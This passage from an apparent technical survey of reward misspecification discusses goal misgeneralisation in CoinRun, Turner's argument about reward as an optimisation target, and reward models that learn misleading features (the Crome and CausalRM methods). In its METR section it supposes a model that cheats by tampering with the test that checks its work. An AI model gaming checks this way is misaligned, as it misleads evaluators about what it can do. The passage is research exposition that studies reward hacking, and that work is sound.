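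*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* makes the much broader claim that a sufficiently capable agent tends to produce catastrophic outcomes if it pursues a fixed objective that concerns only outcomes. The argument assumes that the written objective is always a proxy and that the agent is competent enough to reach outcomes that simple or random behaviour would never reach.

One objection is that designers rarely keep an objective fixed. Randløv and Alstrøm, for example, saw their simulated bicycle going in circles and corrected the reward. Such corrections work only if the first failure is visible and leaves time to try again. Another objection is that a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour limits how far an agent can pursue the proxy, although it also limits how much good the agent can do. Finally, four of the nine proxies that Pan and colleagues tested did no harm even in their largest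 agents, but those agents were far weaker than the ones in the argument, so this is weak evidence against it.

### Cheating on a test of long tasks

The gap between a proxy and an objective can also appear when someone measures a finished system. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. METR calls this length the model's *time horizon*. It is unrelated to the horizon of a return, which is the number of steps over which reward counts.

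Suppose a hypothetical model cheats on some of the longer tasks by tampering with the test that checks its work. Its time horizon might be 10 hours if cheating counts as failure and 240 hours if it counts as success. The model's behaviour is the same under both scoring rules, but the rule that accepts cheating, which is a proxy for the ability to do the task, gives a result 24 times as high.

The two results wouldn't show why the model cheated. It might have learned to because its training rewarded similar behaviour, but testing that would require access to the training rewards and to versions of the model trained without them.

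## Removing a misleading correlation and measuring the gain

Suppose the delivery robot trains only in buildings where the right office is at the far end of the corridor. Its reward counts deliveries correctly, but the robot may learn to go to the end of the corridor instead of reading the names on the doors, because the office's location is a confounding feature.

A confounding feature can also get into the reward itself when the designer can't write the reward down and instead trains a reward model on people's comparisons. If every good delivery that people saw was at the end of a corridor, the model may reward the agent for standing there. An agent that maximises this reward perfectly will then do the wrong thing. In either case, the designer can break the correlation and measure whether the agent does better.

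### A coin at the end of every level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained agents with a correct reward that always coincided with the same feature of the environment. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns a reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent, a neural network that sees only the screen, trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels.

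Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its reward specified. In training, running to the end had earned the same reward as running to the coin.

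Next, they trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Randomizing just 2% of levels made the agents miss the coin much less often in the test, and larger shares helped more. According to a reader's comment on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier account of the work, the failure rate fell to about a third of what it had been. But according to the same comment, agents died or got stuck more often as the coin's position varied more.

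The incentive behind this change was small. An agent that ignored the coin in every level would have lost at most 2% of the available training reward, or 0.2 of the 10 points per level.

Varying the goal's position helped much less at first in a maze. The agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and enlarged that region in steps. The agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. This may be because an agent that goes to the corner still ends up near the cheese when the region is small, whereas a coin in the middle of a level is easy to miss.

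The exact goal that the CoinRun agent learned is hard to determine. Its network has one output that chooses actions and another, the *critic*, that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was high near the end wall and did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. When the agent could walk through the wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. "Move right" therefore describes the agent's behaviour better than "reach the wall". The coin also had some influence, because even agents trained with it only at the end missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

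An agent that misses the coin might lack skill rather than have the wrong goal, so Langosco and colleagues propose a test to distinguish the two. Given an agent's path, the test calculates the probability that the agent was heading for some location rather than following a fixed rule that reacts only to what is in front of it. For paths the researchers constructed in a 20-by-20 grid, this probability was 0.9999 when the path led directly to the wrong place and 0.07 when it mostly wandered. The test requires a list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

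Sometimes the training doesn't determine which goal is right. One agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which is a mistake only if the designer wanted it to go by shape rather than color.

In another maze, the agent earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. In training, there were two chests for every key. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. The researchers suggest that collecting keys is easier to learn because the agent gets feedback on it more often, and they cite the Michigan group's finding that limited agents can do better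 when they train on a proxy. Here, the agent learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves even though nobody had added a bonus for collecting them.

### Whether reward becomes the agent's goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward shapes an agent's behaviour but generally does not become what the agent pursues. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* only if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

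His argument starts from the fact that in algorithms such as PPO, which trained the CoinRun agent, reward affects the agent only through updates to its network. After a rewarded action, the update makes the agent more likely to take similar actions in similar situations. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that result, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. If the robot has never acted in order to get the button pressed, the presses can't strengthen that behaviour.

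Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for getting a lot of reward, in answer to the objection that it selects for the latter. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, an agent that seeks red objects earns as much as one that seeks the goal or the reward. He adds that evolution selected animals for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue it above all else. Some learning algorithms provably find the policy with the most reward, but Turner argues that the proofs' conditions fail in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

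He also thinks a capable robot that cared about tidying might leave the button alone even if it could reach it. Pressing the button would train the robot to press it again, and the trash would stay where it was.

A forum question about Turner's essay, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The planners in the Michigan worm experiments are a clear example because they choose the plan with the highest predicted reward. In 2023, Turner added a note that the essay concerns methods like PPO, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the environment.

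Another objection concerns training in which the reward sometimes doesn't match the task. With the faulty door sensor, for example, a robot that does whatever triggers the sensor earns more reward than one that only delivers parcels, so training favours it. The CoinRun result suggests that a small difference of this kind can be enough. But even this robot's goal might be to trigger the sensor rather than to get reward.

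Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not analysed agents that start out as language models. The text used to train such models describes rewards and programs that seek them, so the models may already show some reward-seeking behaviour, which further training could strengthen. He has since accepted this point and thinks reward optimisers are more likely than he did in 2022, although he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce them.

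The CoinRun experiment can't settle the question, because its agent could never get the reward without getting the coin. It does show that a correct reward can leave the agent's goal undetermined. Turner concludes that designers should choose a reward for the behaviour it reinforces rather than as a statement of what they want. This is close to the Michigan group's view of the agent reward.

### Accurate reward models that train poor policies

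When a reward model is learned from people's comparisons, researchers usually check how often it agrees with comparisons it hasn't seen. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues show that this check can reveal little. They used three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, which they used to generate the comparisons and judge the final policies.

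Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons. They then trained one set of policies on the learned reward and another on the true reward, with three runs of each:

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the learned reward gave the poor policy a higher score than the good one, so the learning algorithm was not at fault. In the feeding task, for example, the poor policy scored 277 and the good one scored 124.

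The data were also less varied than one would expect from 52,326 comparisons. That is exactly how many pairs 324 items can form, so the comparisons probably cover only 324 examples of behaviour. All of these came from a skilled policy with different amounts of random action mixed in. The test comparisons came from another 60 examples of the same type.

The errors differed by task. In Reacher, joint speed was slightly correlated with true reward in the training data, so the model gave it a small positive weight. The trained arm folded up and spun at speeds far beyond those in the data, where the small weight produced a large reward. In the feeding task, the spoon had nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a lower signed distance, so a spoon 10 cm behind the mouth (−10) scored higher than one at the mouth (0), and the robot moved the spoon towards the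 back of the person's head. In the itch task, the model put too much weight on the movement of two joints, and the arm flailed.

Tien and colleagues then changed one part of the setup at a time. In Reacher, they removed inputs that have no effect on the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds. Performance improved drastically, almost in proportion to the number of inputs removed. Removing such inputs helped little in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the distance to the mouth, which the model needs.

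Hiding a relevant input also hurt performance. When the reward model for feeding couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and success fell from 97% to 4%. In the itch task, none of the attempted fixes worked until the reward model had an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch.

Random errors in the comparisons also made the policies worse, but often didn't lower the reward models' accuracy on new comparisons. Some reward models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% produced worse policies than models with 98.5%, so a designer who chose between them by validation accuracy would have chosen the wrong one.

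### Paired examples for language models

Reward models for language models can learn to favour long answers, particular formats or agreement with the user. Some remedies require the designer to name the misleading feature in advance. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), for example, adds a training penalty that discourages the reward model from relying on a specified feature. This is useful for known problems such as length, but designers can't list every feature that a model might exploit.

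Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, specify what should matter instead. Their method, Crome, works as follows:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that ought to decide how good an answer is, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of those qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The original and the rewrite form a new pair, with the better one marked as preferred.
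3. The method attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie, because neither answer is any use there.
4. A filter keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.
5. The new reward model trains on the original pairs and the new ones together.

Let Δ be the difference between the scores of the two answers, and let σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) be the probability that the model gives to the first answer being better. When the first answer is the preferred one, training minimises −ln σ(Δ), which rewards a large gap. For ties, it minimises

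−½ · [ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)]

This is smallest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign on this term, apparently by a slip.)

The ties are there because the rewrites are imperfect. A clearer answer may also be longer, so the pairs from step 2 could teach the model to favour length. Labelling the same two answers a tie under an unrelated question is meant to teach the model that length alone should not raise the reward. A flexible model could still learn to ignore length in irrelevant answers and reward it in relevant ones.

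Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. RRM, an earlier method, also adds comparisons designed to remove misleading cues. The table gives accuracy for reward models built on the same 9-billion-parameter language model:

| Model that wrote Crome's new examples | Ordinary reward model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
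| Gemma-3-27B | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.2% |

Crome is clearly more accurate, but the table doesn't show that misleading features caused the ordinary model's errors. Crome trained on more examples, and a more capable language model generated them. Some of the gain may come from that model's knowledge of good answers. Srivastava and colleagues take the second row as a sign that the method's strength goes beyond the knowledge of the model that generates the examples. However, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 when they used a weaker model to generate them, so the choice of model seems to matter a good deal.

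reWordBench is a more relevant test because it changes the RewardBench examples in ways that keep their meaning, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Crome beat RRM on 21 of the 23 types of change, but its accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to RewardBench, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Crome therefore already had much of its lead on the original examples.

Versions trained without the ties did worse than every version trained with them. This is better evidence that misleading features did some harm, since both groups include the rewrites from step 2, but the ties also add training data.

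### A separate place for irrelevant features

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) change the reward model itself in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their method, CausalRM, starts from the list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a question and its answer. An encoder converts this list into two parts, labelled causal and non-causal, and the reward depends only on the causal part. A decoder has to reconstruct the original list from both parts, so the non-causal part has to hold anything missing from the causal part.

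Another small network, the *adversary*, learns to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part. The encoder learns to make the adversary fail, which pushes out of that part anything that helps predict preferences. A penalty also limits how much information each part can carry.

These rules can't guarantee that the labels "causal" and "non-causal" are accurate, because they sort features by whether they predict people's choices, not by whether they cause them. If people chose the longer answer in most of the training pairs, length predicts their choices. The adversary then pushes length out of the non-causal part, and it may well end up in the causal part, where it affects the reward. The limit on information might counteract this, but that isn't obvious, so the case for the method depends on its test results.

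In one of these tests, Yang and colleagues planted a misleading feature by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. If they added it to each answer independently, only the preferred answer has the phrase in 64% of pairs, and only the rejected one has it in 4%. A reward model that looked for the phrase and guessed in the remaining 32% would be right 80% of the time. The ordinary reward model is right only about 71% of the time on the original data, so training strongly favors relying on the phrase.

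In the test data, they added the phrase to 30% of preferred answers and 30% of rejected ones, so it no longer helped predict which answer was preferred. The comparison includes two earlier methods. GoalRM trains the model's internal representation to distinguish good answers from bad ones, and InfoRM limits the information that reaches the reward but has no separate non-causal part.

| Reward model | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, planted phrase | Change in points |
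|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6% | 59.2% | −11.4 |
| GoalRM | 71.1% | 62.2% | −8.9 |
| InfoRM | 70.8% | 66.8% | −4.0 |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% | −1.7 |

The ordinary model's fall is good evidence that the phrase caused harm, because the answers and people's preferences were otherwise the same. Yang and colleagues added the phrase themselves, so they knew it had nothing to do with quality. Natural features are harder to handle because they vary more than a fixed phrase and may be partly relevant to quality.

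They also trained language models to solve mathematics problems with each reward model and checked the final answers against the correct ones. The figures below are averages over three runs:

| Reward model | Accuracy of the reward model | Correct answers, familiar tests | Correct answers, new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
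| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

On the familiar tests, CausalRM gained 6.2 points over the ordinary reward model. GoalRM gained 4.7 points without separating irrelevant features from relevant ones, so most of the gain doesn't depend on that step. CausalRM's 1.5-point lead over GoalRM has a rough 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.8 points.

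As in the robot tasks, the reward model's accuracy was a poor guide to the policy's performance. InfoRM's reward model was only 1.8 points less accurate than the ordinary one, but the policy trained with it solved 20 points fewer of the familiar problems. The large gap between CausalRM and InfoRM may not be entirely due to the separate non-causal part that CausalRM adds. InfoRM made the language model much worse than it was before training, so its settings may also have been unsuitable.

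Yang and colleagues sorted preferred mathematics answers by length and compared the average reward in each group. The averages for CausalRM hardly varied, while the other reward models clearly gave shorter answers higher rewards. Similar averages aren't necessarily correct, however. If long solutions contain mistakes more often, even a perfect reward model would score them lower on average. Scoring the same solution written at different lengths would be a more direct test of length bias.

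### What an improvement proves

These comparisons all test whether the agent or reward model does better once the misleading feature is removed. To conclude that the feature did harm, a researcher has to keep everything else equal, including the amount of training data.

Suppose a reward model scores 70% on a test, then 76% after training on 10,000 extra pairs in which length is unrelated to quality. The 6-point gain combines the effects of breaking the link between length and quality and of having more data. If 10,000 extra pairs that kept the link would have raised the score to 74%, breaking the link accounts for only 2 points. Both sets of extra pairs should come from the same writer, and both models should get the same amount of tuning.

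The CoinRun experiment comes close to this standard. The agents with 2% of the coins moved had the same reward and learning algorithm as the others, and the test measured whether they reached the coin. Removing inputs in Reacher meets the standard slightly less well, because it also gives the reward model fewer inputs to learn from. A stricter version would keep the inputs but shuffle their values between examples, so that they carried no information about the reward.

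The judge of the result must also be free of the bias under study. Checking answers to mathematics problems avoids length bias, because a correct answer is correct at any length. For open-ended conversation, Yang and colleagues used the language model Qwen3-Max as the judge. It preferred the answers from CausalRM's policy in 55% of comparisons and those from the ordinary reward model's policy in 12%, and the rest were ties. Srivastava and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the answers that different reward models picked from 32 written by a language model. It preferred Crome's pick in 45% of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 22%.

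A judge that prefers long answers can distort such results in either direction. Suppose each extra 100 words adds 0.4 to the log-odds that the judge prefers an answer. If two policies write equally good answers but one writes 200 words more, the longer answer wins 69% of the time. If removing a bias towards length makes answers shorter, the judge's preference will hide some of the benefit. If the old reward model favoured short answers, as in the mathematics task, the new policy may write longer ones and appear better than it is. Comparing only answers of similar length would remove most of this distortion. Srivastava and colleagues also used their procedure on school mathematics problems, where correctness doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, and Crome was consistently ahead there.

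A lack of improvement doesn't prove that the feature was harmless. The reward model may come to rely on another misleading feature, such as headings instead of length. The removed feature may also have carried some useful information. If longer answers tend to be more complete, and completeness is part of what people want, a reward model that ignores length may lose about as much as it gains.

A test can also change more than the researchers intended. In their 2021 account, jbkjr and Langosco examined which parts of the screen affected the critic's estimate in an existing CoinRun agent. The coin affected the estimate in ordinary levels but generally not after they had moved it. Jacob Hilton pointed out that the agent had trained on the original version of the game, while the levels with moved coins came from a later version that looks slightly different. The coin's new position may therefore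 explain only part of the change.
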